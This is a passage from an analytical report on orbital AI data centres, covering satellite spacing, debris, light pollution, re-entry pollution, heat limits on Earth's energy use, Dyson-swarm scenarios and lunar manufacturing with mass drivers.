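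Safe spacing is a much tighter limit. SpaceX's letter describes about 245,000 satellites between 707 and 744 km, in 22 layers less than 2 km apart. Each layer has two rings, and neighbours in a ring are about 8 km apart. At 120 kilowatts each, these satellites would supply 29 gigawatts. Repeating this pattern from 600 to 2,000 km would supply about one terawatt, but the higher satellites would be exposed to much stronger radiation. Reaching several terawatts would require tighter packing, such as Google's proposed 81-satellite clusters. One cluster every 10 km would put more than 60 times as many satellites in a ring as SpaceX plans, but nobody has flown such a cluster.

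Several companies want orbits at overlapping altitudes. Starcloud has applied for orbits between 600 and 850 km, according to *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026). Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites between 500 and 1,800 km, and Cowboy Space for 20,000 between 700 and 1,000 km, according to *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026).

Half of the places in SpaceX's plan are in orbits tilted about 30° to the equator, which pass through Earth's shadow on every lap, rather than in dawn-dusk orbits. *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* gives the sunlit share of such tilted orbits as 64% at 500 km, rising to 77% at 2,000 km. By Turyshev's energy formula, with a battery that returns 90% of the energy stored, AI1's 150-kilowatt array could support an average of about 92 kilowatts at 500 km. A million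 satellites divided evenly between the two kinds of orbit would then supply about 106 gigawatts instead of 120, and half of them would need large batteries.

### Collisions and debris

Rivals told the FCC that a million satellites would crowd out everyone else. SpaceX replied that its fleet would occupy 0.005% of the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, counting a tube 1 km wide around each orbit. The arithmetic is right, but volume is a poor measure of collision risk. Satellites in the same orbit travel together and approach one another slowly, so the danger comes from objects on crossing paths, such as dead satellites and debris, which can approach at 10 km per second.

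SpaceX has the best safety record to build on. Forethought reports no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation. But a million satellites would accumulate that many satellite-years in ten days, and each would have nearly seven times the panel area of a current Starlink. At 95% confidence, the record is consistent with up to one failure per 9,000 satellite-years, or about 110 a year in a fleet of a million. This estimate doesn't account for the larger panel area.

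Each Starlink satellite already dodges other objects about 40 times a year. At that rate, a million satellites would together make more than one manoeuvre every second. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite doesn't grow with the size of the fleet. That is true of the risk from natural meteoroids and existing debris, but each satellite would encounter other satellites more often in a larger fleet.

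Satellites that stop responding are the harder problem because they can't dodge. SpaceX calculates that a dead satellite at 550 to 585 km would fall out of orbit in 1.2 to 1.9 years, with a 0.03 to 0.07% chance of hitting something large on the way. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 1% of Starlinks fail in orbit. If 1% of the 200,000 satellites SpaceX plans below 600 km also failed, the dead ones would cause roughly one collision every five years. SpaceX's calculation leaves out the solar arrays because its impact tests suggest they produce negligible debris. Including them would raise the estimated number of collisions up to eightfold.

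Most of the fleet would fly higher, where the air is thinner and dead satellites stay up longer. Extending the trend in SpaceX's figures suggests that a dead satellite would stay up for about ten years at 715 km. At 1,000 km, it would stay up for decades or centuries. SpaceX has promised the FCC a debris analysis for these higher orbits before it uses them.

Each collision makes fragments that can cause more collisions. If fragments form faster than the atmosphere removes them, debris keeps multiplying even after launches stop, a process called the Kessler syndrome. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, warns that orbital data centres could trigger it, but doesn't calculate how likely this is or how many satellites it would take. Forethought doubts that crowding will stop orbital computing, but expects it to require better traffic control and eventually a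 way to remove debris. Neither bases its view on a simulation of a million satellites, so how many satellites can orbit safely remains unknown.

### The night sky

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower magnitudes are brighter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars visible without a telescope are around magnitude 6 or 7.

Boley and colleagues simulated SpaceX's full plan, treating each 800-square-metre satellite as a matte sphere that reflects 20% of the sunlight reaching it. This model had matched the average brightness of early Starlink satellites. At 6 p.m. in midwinter at 30° latitude, the simulation shows 79,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 well above the horizon, compared with about 470 stars.

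SpaceX says it aims to make its satellites fainter than magnitude 7 by shading them and tilting their surfaces away from Earth. By Boley and colleagues' formula, an untreated satellite 700 km overhead is about magnitude 0, as bright as the brightest stars, so SpaceX would have to dim it roughly 600-fold. Present methods don't achieve that. Marcy gives magnitudes of 6 to 7.5 for current Starlinks, which are already dimmed. With the same treatment, satellites with nearly seven times the panel area would be about magnitude 4 to 5 at the same height, and easy to see.

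Making satellites dimmer in visible light doesn't help infrared astronomy, because their radiators have to emit infrared, even in Earth's shadow. SpaceX says it is working with the US National Science Foundation on guidelines, since none exist. Brightness doesn't physically limit the number of satellites. It would limit the fleet only if a government regulated it, and the FCC has ruled that astronomy is outside its authority.

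### Soot and aluminium oxide

Each Starship launch burns about 4,500 tonnes of methane and liquid oxygen. Launching a million tonnes of cargo a year would take about 30 million tonnes of propellant, some of it burned in the stratosphere. Soot matters more there than near the ground because no rain washes it out. Forethought considers rocket soot negligible at today's launch rates but possibly significant at thousands of Starship flights a year. Methane burns more cleanly than the fuels in most earlier rockets, so estimating the effect requires measurements of Starship's exhaust.

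The environmental comparison includes carbon emissions as well as soot. Forethought estimates that building and replacing an orbital fleet emits 20 to 45 times less carbon than running the same data centres on the ground with gas power. The advantage falls to 2 to 5 times if the ground data centres use solar power with some gas backup, and a fully renewable ground data centre would be cleaner than an orbital one.

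Re-entry may be a bigger obstacle. Once the fleet stops growing, as much satellite mass comes down each year as goes up. When satellites burn up, much of their aluminium becomes fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel describes a simulation of this by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which assumed that 10,000 tonnes a year re-enter above the equator. In the simulation, the particles drifted away from the tropics and accumulated beyond 30° north and south, at heights of 10 to 30 km. They changed temperatures in the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere, by 1.5 °C, which weakened the springtime ozone hole. The finding means that re-entering satellites can alter the upper atmosphere, though a smaller ozone hole may itself be welcome.

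A million 3-tonne satellites with five-year lives would bring down 600,000 tonnes a year, 60 times the simulated 10,000 tonnes. Musk's million tonnes would be 100 times the simulated amount, and van Berkel puts the upper end of Musk's ambitions at 1,000 times. It makes little difference whether the 10,000 tonnes refers to satellites or oxide. Aluminium gains 89% in mass when it oxidises, so a satellite that was about half aluminium could produce its own mass in oxide.

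At 25 kg per kilowatt, the simulation covers re-entries from a fleet of only about 2 gigawatts. Simply multiplying the simulated effects by 60 or 100 would not give reliable results for larger fleets, because denser clouds of particles clump together and fall faster, while other effects may grow disproportionately.

SpaceX proposes to deploy in phases, measure the effects and adjust, but the delay between launch and re-entry makes this less reassuring. A satellite launched in 2030 burns up around 2035, so by the time scientists can measure one year's re-entries, SpaceX may have launched another five years' worth. The 200,000 satellites planned below 600 km would alone account for 120,000 tonnes of re-entering material a year, 12 times the simulated amount.

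### What the remedies cost

Higher orbits offer more room. Boley and colleagues calculate that a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit above about 1,400 km avoids Earth's shadow all year, and Bargatin and colleagues chose an altitude of 1,600 km for this reason. However, chips at these heights face stronger radiation, and dead satellites stay in orbit almost indefinitely. Higher satellites also stay sunlit for more of the night, which is worse for astronomers. The International Astronomical Union recommends staying below 600 km.

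Operators could avoid the pollution from re-entry by keeping dead satellites out of the atmosphere. SpaceX has asked the FCC for permission to send some satellites from above 600 km into disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun. Raising a satellite from 700 km to just above 2,000 km takes a speed change of about 0.6 km per second. With an electric thruster whose exhaust leaves at 25 km per second, the propellant adds less than 3% to the satellite's mass. But if operators moved 800,000 of the million satellites there every five years, four million dead ones would accumulate in 25 years, because air resistance removes almost nothing from that orbit. Sending them into orbit around the Sun would avoid this buildup, but spiralling out that far takes a speed change of about 7.5 km per second. The propellant would add around 35% to each satellite's mass, which would require a third more launches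 and produce a third more soot.

Fewer, larger satellites would be easier to track. Marcy considers arrays 4 km across that supply 5 gigawatts each, so about 20 would match a 100-gigawatt fleet. But those 20 would still expose about 320 square kilometres to debris, and structures that size can't easily dodge it. Robots or astronauts would have to assemble them in orbit. From the ground, each would look nearly as wide as the Moon and brighter than Venus.

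Lighter satellites would reduce the number of launches, the soot from rockets and the pollution from re-entry. Keeping 100 gigawatts of satellites in orbit, each lasting five years, would mean launching and disposing of 980,000 tonnes a year if they weighed 49 kg per kilowatt, or 200,000 tonnes at 10 kg per kilowatt. Doubling their lifetime would halve either figure, if operators were willing to run ten-year-old chips. Even at 10 kg per kilowatt, satellites lasting five years would bring down 20 times the tonnage used in the atmospheric simulation.

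## Scenarios of AI expansion across the solar system

Musk's launch plans imply a fleet that would level off at about 500 gigawatts at most, a fortieth of the power humanity uses today. Some researchers expect far more in the long run. They argue that once AI and robots can do all the work of industry, machines can build more machines without human workers. Production would then double every year or two, reach Earth's physical limits within a couple of decades, and continue on other planets, on asteroids and in orbit around the Sun. In this scenario, AI would also use much of the energy.

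### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought that they describe as rough, divide this growth into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that firms would become about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of roughly tenfold.

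In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and automated factories build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology. One of their estimates starts from US manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that went into new factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this. Their other estimate assumes a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, which pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the time and cost of building new factories lengthens the doubling time to about a year. These estimates are rough, and at one point in their appendix they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years".

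The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at very small scales. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

The speed-up between the second and third stages depends on learning. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that cheaper robots also multiply faster. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first six doublings take four and a half years, and all later ones, however many there are, take less than another year and a half in total. In their most aggressive calculation, robots would be doubling in less than a second by the time they reached the limit of Earth's energy supply, which suggests that the learning rule fails long before then.

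### Growth limits from input-output tables

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses more detailed evidence. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself:

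x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials and services that industries use up, D the equipment they replace, and K the equipment they hold, all per dollar of output. The output left after the first two terms can go into new equipment, and g is the resulting growth rate.

Suppose there were only one industry, and it spent 60 cents of each dollar of output on materials and replacements. That would leave 40 cents for new equipment. If it needed 80 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, it could grow at a rate of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year, and would double in 1.4 years.

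Binder's results for the real tables assume that factories run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance. Each row keeps the restrictions above it.

| Restriction added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
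| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These figures assume no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour. They also apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. In the later article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects that shift to take several years, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two.

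The tables are good evidence about industry on Earth, where factories have air, water, rich ores and fossil fuels. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four-hour batteries lowers the growth rate in the second row from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, a doubling time of about 1.5 years. The lower rate is a better starting point for space, which has no oil. But no comparable table exists for the Moon or Mercury, because neither has any industry.

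### Solar power that doubles in weeks

In Binder's tables, energy production takes longer to repay its cost than any other sector. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore examines how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy needed to build a copy of itself. Today's large solar farms take about a year to do this. Much of the material in their panels is there so that they last 25 years outdoors, which is unnecessary if the whole system doubles every few weeks.

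Binder therefore designs panels to last one year. They are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. Robots would unroll the film and staple it to the ground. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, would supply power at night.

With a 1,000 km transmission line, this system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about 10 days. Binder calculates a doubling time of 16 days when the factories and the time needed to build them are included. The doubling time ranges from about 10 days to a month across the designs considered, with delays of up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain.

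Other bottlenecks could keep the whole economy from doubling in weeks. In the input-output model, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could also be harder to speed up than energy. The design also has unproven parts, including a battery catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours.

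### Earth's heat ceiling

All the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and absorbs about 70% of it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Extra heat equal to 1% of that would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts.

Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% increase in heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%:

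ΔT/T ≈ ¼ × ΔP/P

Earth radiates to space like a body at about 255 K, which gives a rise of about 0.6 K. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same rule to the surface temperature, which gives 0.7 K. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20 terawatts. The 1% level is therefore 60 times present use, or about six doublings. The extra heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam put the present greenhouse effect of human emissions at 2.7 watts per square metre. The 1% level is more a warning line than a hard limit, but further growth quickly becomes dangerous. Ten doublings from present use would warm the planet by more than 10 K.

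| Level of power | Watts | Doublings from 2022 | Years, at 2.2 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2022 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 | 13 |
| Binder's solar film on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 18 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 29 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 97 |

The Sun's output is about two billion times the sunlight that Earth intercepts, which is why these scenarios extend beyond Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that solar power in space could raise it another billionfold.

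Solar power on the ground raises the limit somewhat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. But panels are darker than most of what they cover. If a panel reflects 10% of sunlight and the planet reflects 30% on average, the panel absorbs an extra 20% of the sunlight that hits it. At 25% efficiency, each watt of electricity then adds 0.8 watts of heat to the planet. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

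In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose using space as a "thermal quarantine zone" for data centres. They point out that rockets release heat too, so a satellite must run long enough to offset the heat from its launch. This takes only about three months at 25 kg per kilowatt, because a Starship burning about 1,000 tonnes of methane would carry 6 megawatts of computing. However, some of the heat from satellites in low orbit would still reach Earth, including about a quarter of the infrared from an upright radiator at 600 km.

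None of this is a reason to build orbital data centres now. The world's data centres averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025, so they could double more than 14 times before their heat alone reached the 1% level. At the growth rate the IEA projects to 2030, this would take over 70 years. The heat limit matters within decades only if industry as a whole starts growing as fast as Binder's tables allow.

### Dyson's shell and Bradbury's computers

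The idea of using a star's whole output long predates the current interest in AI. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with material from its planets, and that astronomers could look for the infrared radiation this material gave off. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) describes Dyson's example as a shell 2 to 3 metres thick, made from Jupiter. Dyson soon explained that a solid shell would be mechanically impossible and that he meant a great many separate objects in orbit, now called a Dyson swarm.

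In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed using the swarm as a computer. He imagined several swarms nested like Russian dolls. Computers in the innermost layer would run on sunlight and shed their heat outwards, and each larger, cooler layer would run on the heat from the layer inside it.

The temperatures follow from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. A complete black shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating outwards, would settle at about 394 K. A shell four times as far away would have 16 times the area and settle at 197 K. A heat engine working between those temperatures could turn at most half of the heat into useful work:

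1 − 197/394 = 0.5

The outer computers would turn that work back into heat and radiate it. Each extra layer therefore gets more computing from the same sunlight but needs far more material.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper mainly about why humans see no sign of aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of its star's energy. To show that humans could build such a swarm, they proposed making it from material taken from Mercury, drawing on an unpublished analysis by Bradbury.

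Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. The panels power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors that beam power back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they receive, that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material, that half the material is usable, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. They calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

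"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings, or about one every seven months. A square metre of collector near Mercury would deliver about 3,000 watts, of which 300 would go into lifting rock off the planet. Building another square metre requires lifting about 8 kg of rock at 9 megajoules per kilogram, which would take less than three days. Energy therefore adds little to the schedule, and almost all of the 31 years comes from the assumed five-year delay in turning the rock into working collectors.

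That delay is an assumed figure meant to cover all of the industrial work. The plan budgets energy for mining and refining but includes no mass or construction time for the mines, refineries and launchers, whose number would have to grow 10¹⁶-fold along with the collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works is true of energy, but the same 55 doublings would take 275 years if the factories doubled only every five years. Their paper also cites a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a 500-tonne probe that would need 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly.

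Their collectors are also much simpler than AI satellites, with no computers or radiators, and weigh 3.9 kg per square metre, or about 1.3 kg per kilowatt delivered. At Musk's target of 10 kg per kilowatt, satellites that turned 20% of the Sun's output into electricity would weigh more than twice as much as Mercury. Cooling would also be harder at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where the flat black panel that settles at 58 °C near Earth would reach about 260 °C. That is far too hot for present chips, so the computers would need shade and large radiators or would have to sit farther from the Sun.

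The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* argues that heat would limit how fast the planet could be taken apart. Near the end of the plan, the swarm would send a large share of the Sun's power to Mercury. If all of that power became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K. If the surface were kept at that temperature and half the power went into lifting material, taking the planet apart would take about 850 years.

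This rules out the 31-year schedule but not the swarm. The energy needed falls roughly in proportion to the mass removed, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. With collectors of 0.1 kg per square metre, builders would need less than 3% of Mercury and could lift it in under 40 years at the same surface temperature. They could also use asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and spread out, but the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

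### A slower swarm around Mars

Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, estimated that a swarm around Mars would supply about 18 terawatts, roughly what humanity used in 2019, within fifty years of the start of construction. The Mercury plan would pass that level in its first decade and eventually supply 10¹³ times as much power.

| | Armstrong and Sandberg | Smith |
|---|---|---|
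| Planet | Mercury | Mars |
| Sunlight per square metre | 9,000 W | 387 W |
| Power at the end | 1.3 × 10²⁶ W | 1.8 × 10¹³ W |
| Time | 31 years | 50 years |
| Workforce | Machines that build more machines | Machines and people, with supplies from Earth |

Smith's 5.5 billion satellites would be folding mirrors 20 metres across, each weighing about 290 kg with its equipment. They would reflect sunlight to stations on Mars, which would convert it to electricity and beam the power to Earth. Finishing in fifty years would mean launching an average of 3.5 satellites every second. The chosen orbit of 55 km is a mistake, because even Mars's thin air would bring the mirrors down almost immediately at that height. Higher orbits would fix this but would need larger receiving stations or narrower beams.

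Weaker sunlight accounts for only a factor of 23 between the two results. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how fully industry can reproduce itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually automate any task, including building new factories, and they allow up to a few millennia for the technology to arrive before their 31 years begin. Smith assumes that work starts by 2040 with equipment that crews could plausibly use, and that supply missions leave whenever Mars is in the right position, about every two years.

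Smith chose Mars partly because it is easier to reach than Mercury. One spacecraft took seven months to reach Mars, while BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, was due to spend seven years travelling to Mercury. The journey delays only the start of a factory that makes all its own parts, but a factory that depends on chips from Earth has to wait for a delivery whenever it expands. It could not double in size within weeks, however fast its robots worked.

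### Steps that nobody has worked out

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult its predicted projects would be. Epoch AI considers it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but doesn't think this shows that AI could build a Dyson swarm within a few years. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, state what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and estimate the time and resources required. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this, Binder's solar design.

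Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would invent, researchers can study the weaker case of what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build in a few years. If those AIs could build something, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, researchers would at least learn which abilities matter.

Exploratory engineering, the study of machines that physics allows but nobody can yet build, has had some successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI cites this example but admits that it picked favourable ones. The swarm plans also depend on how fast an industry could make the machines, a question Tsiolkovsky's work did not answer for rockets.

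The largest extrapolation in these scenarios is from industry on Earth to industry elsewhere. Binder's tables draw on existing factories, so six doublings of a similar economy can at least be calculated from data. No such data exist for the next 38 doublings, from Earth's heat ceiling to the Sun's output. Those would depend on mines and refineries working in vacuum, materials that nobody has processed at scale, and robots that maintain one another. A single missing step could slow all the others. Even a finished swarm would need constant upkeep. Project Dyson (2026), a website with plans for such a swarm, reports Lacki's finding that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years.

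Growth could also stall on Earth. Binder considers a case where humans must still do one in 20 tasks. Production could then grow 20-fold, as workers moved into those tasks from the rest, before labour ran short again. Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If it hadn't, growth would stop short of the 60-fold increase that reaches the heat ceiling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* forecasts that AI will greatly speed up science and technology, but that economic growth will be far below what these scenarios need.

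### Whether demand would last

Being physically able to grow doesn't mean anyone would want to. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) notes that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Human consumption probably wouldn't drive industry off Earth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even a 20-fold increase, a little over four doublings, would stay under the heat ceiling if energy use grew in proportion to output.

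Binder expects competition to keep growth going. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested all its output and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A country that banned automated industry could fall behind militarily, and an agreement to stop would have to cover every country able to build the robots. Binder concludes that someone would build automated industry anyway.

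This argument is good for the first few doublings, when rivals are close, but it applies less well to the fortieth. A country or an AI system thousands of times stronger than its rivals would no longer need to grow to protect itself, and might prefer to leave Mercury alone. Continued growth would then depend on having an unlimited use for energy, and computing is the most obvious candidate.

To judge these scenarios, we therefore need to know whether industry in space can expand itself using local material and few supplies from Earth, and how much computing each watt can provide. If chips became a thousand times more efficient, AI computing could double ten times without using more power. It could then double about 24 times in total, instead of 14, before the heat from data centres became a reason to leave Earth.

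## Building computers from lunar and asteroid material

If rockets have to lift every satellite from Earth, computing in space can grow only as fast as launches do. Several plans would avoid this limit by making things in space from material found there, which is called in-situ resource use. Most of them start with the Moon, which is about three days' flight away and has soil rich in oxygen, silicon and metals.

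### Leaving the Moon without a rocket

An object escapes the Moon's gravity at 2.38 km per second. The energy needed is

½v² = ½ × 2,380² = 2.8 million joules per kilogram

or about 0.8 kilowatt-hours. Escaping Earth takes 63 megajoules per kilogram, 22 times as much. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, quotes a similar ratio of about 20 from Jaret Matthews, who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 34 megajoules, but a rocket uses far more because it also has to lift its own fuel. The methane in a Starship releases about 330 megajoules for each kilogram of cargo, assuming 150 tonnes per flight.

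The Moon also has no air to slow or heat a satellite, so a machine on the surface, called a mass driver, could accelerate it to full speed. The mass driver would push satellites along a track with magnets, much as magnets propel some high-speed trains.

A mass driver would save more money by replacing the rocket than by saving fuel. Forethought estimates that a Starship launch would cost $93 per kg if each stage flew ten times, and that propellant and ground operations would make up only about $13 of that. Most of the rest pays for the rocket. This estimate conflicts with the view of Patrick Suermann, a construction scientist at Texas A&M University, who says that fuel is the most expensive part of a launch (Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

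The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the satellite can survive. The table assumes no energy losses and a 3-tonne satellite, the mass that SpaceX gave the FCC.

| Acceleration | Track length | Time on track | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 58 km | 49 s | 350 MW |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | 2.4 s | 7 GW |
| 1,000 g | 290 m | 0.24 s | 70 GW |

Satellites on ordinary rockets already withstand about 5 g, but reaching lunar escape speed at that acceleration would take a 58 km track. Two standard steel rails of that length would weigh about 7,000 tonnes even without magnets, so builders would need to make the track from lunar metal or design satellites tough enough for a shorter one. The speed is achievable. In 2008 the US Navy fired a 3.2 kg projectile from an electromagnetic gun at 2.5 km per second, slightly faster than lunar escape speed, but the projectile reached that speed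 within a few metres, at an acceleration that would destroy a satellite.

Suermann suggests launching from the Moon to low Earth orbit, among other destinations. A satellite falling from the Moon would reach Earth at about 11 km per second and would have to lose around 3 km per second to stay in a low orbit. Leaving it in deep space is easier and would avoid the crowding, soot and re-entry pollution that may limit fleets near Earth, but its chips would lose the protection of Earth's magnetic field.

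### What SpaceX proposes

SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a set of documents for investors, includes plans for solar-powered lunar factories, equipped with a mass driver, that would make AI satellites and "grow AI compute to terawatts annually". SpaceX says in its main filing, quoted in Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (2026), that it would use lunar raw materials and ship the chips from Earth. Meyerson adds in *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let’s Get Ready For Hyperdrive* (2026) that lunar material would supply most of the physical structure. He runs Interlune, a company that wants to mine the Moon and would benefit from cheaper transport.

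Musk's own target is much larger. When SpaceX merged with xAI, he wrote that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*. The next table shows what different targets would require, assuming 120 kilowatts and 3 tonnes per satellite. The last column uses 80 megajoules per kilogram, which *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives as the energy needed to make aluminium with simple equipment.

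| Computing added per year | Satellites | Mass | Continuous power to make the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8,300 | 25,000 tonnes | 63 MW |
| 1 TW | 8.3 million | 25 million tonnes | 63 GW |
| 1,000 TW | 8.3 billion | 25 billion tonnes | 63 TW |

Adding a terawatt of capacity a year would take about a third as much metal as the world's aluminium smelters produce, and a launch every four seconds. Adding a thousand terawatts a year would take about 13 times the world's steel output and three times the energy humanity uses. Musk says this would capture a "non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". At a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, with 20% efficient panels that never wore out, capturing 1% of the Sun's light would take about 770 million years. Musk's claim therefore requires the factories to keep multiplying.

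Musk has said that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. But SpaceX has warned investors that its lunar and orbital plans depend on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). The law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail.

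NASA may pay for some of the early infrastructure. In November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for lunar delivery contracts worth up to $10 billion. It plans to build up power, cargo transport and communications at its Moon base between 2029 and 2032. These would help any later factory, although the base is meant for research rather than for producing thousands of tonnes of metal.

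### Oxygen and bulk metals

Lunar soil is roughly 43% oxygen and 21% silicon by mass. Aluminium makes up about 7% of the soil on the dark plains and up to 14% in the pale highlands, while iron is more common on the plains. The oxygen is chemically bound to the metals and silicon in minerals, so one process can produce both oxygen and metal.

Oxygen would be useful even before factories could make satellites, because it makes up 78% of Starship's propellant by mass. In 2025, Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated that making a kilogram of liquid oxygen from soil rich in iron and titanium would take about 24 kilowatt-hours, or 87 megajoules. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes at least 31 megajoules, and smelters on Earth use about 50.

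Those smelters also burn up carbon electrodes, using roughly 0.4 kg of carbon for each kilogram of aluminium. Lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so replacing the carbon used to make one kilogram of aluminium would mean processing about 4 tonnes of soil. A lunar smelter would have to recycle its carbon or use electrodes that don't burn.

NASA's MOXIE is the only machine to have made oxygen on another planet. It ran 16 times on the Perseverance rover between 2021 and 2023 and produced 122 grams, at up to 12 grams an hour. MOXIE showed that a small chemical plant can work repeatedly after a launch and landing. But it made oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Mars's air, so it did not test the digging or melting needed on the Moon.

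Researchers have tested those steps on Earth with simulated lunar soil. In 2020 a team led by Beth Lomax at the University of Glasgow placed the simulated soil in molten salt at 950 °C and passed a current through it, which removed 96% of the oxygen in 50 hours and left a mixture of metal alloys. However, the team detected only about a third of the oxygen as gas, because much of the rest corroded the reactor. Such corrosion would be a serious problem for a factory that has to run for years without new parts.

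NASA and the company Sierra Space have also tested a reactor in a vacuum chamber. A laser heated simulated soil until its oxygen combined with carbon to form carbon monoxide, from which further steps can recover the oxygen. Vacuum tests are more realistic, but they can't reproduce the Moon's weak gravity for long. During electrolysis in weak gravity, bubbles rise more slowly and can cling to the electrodes. Lomax's team predicted from experiments with water that electrolysis would produce about 11% less oxygen on the Moon than on Earth.

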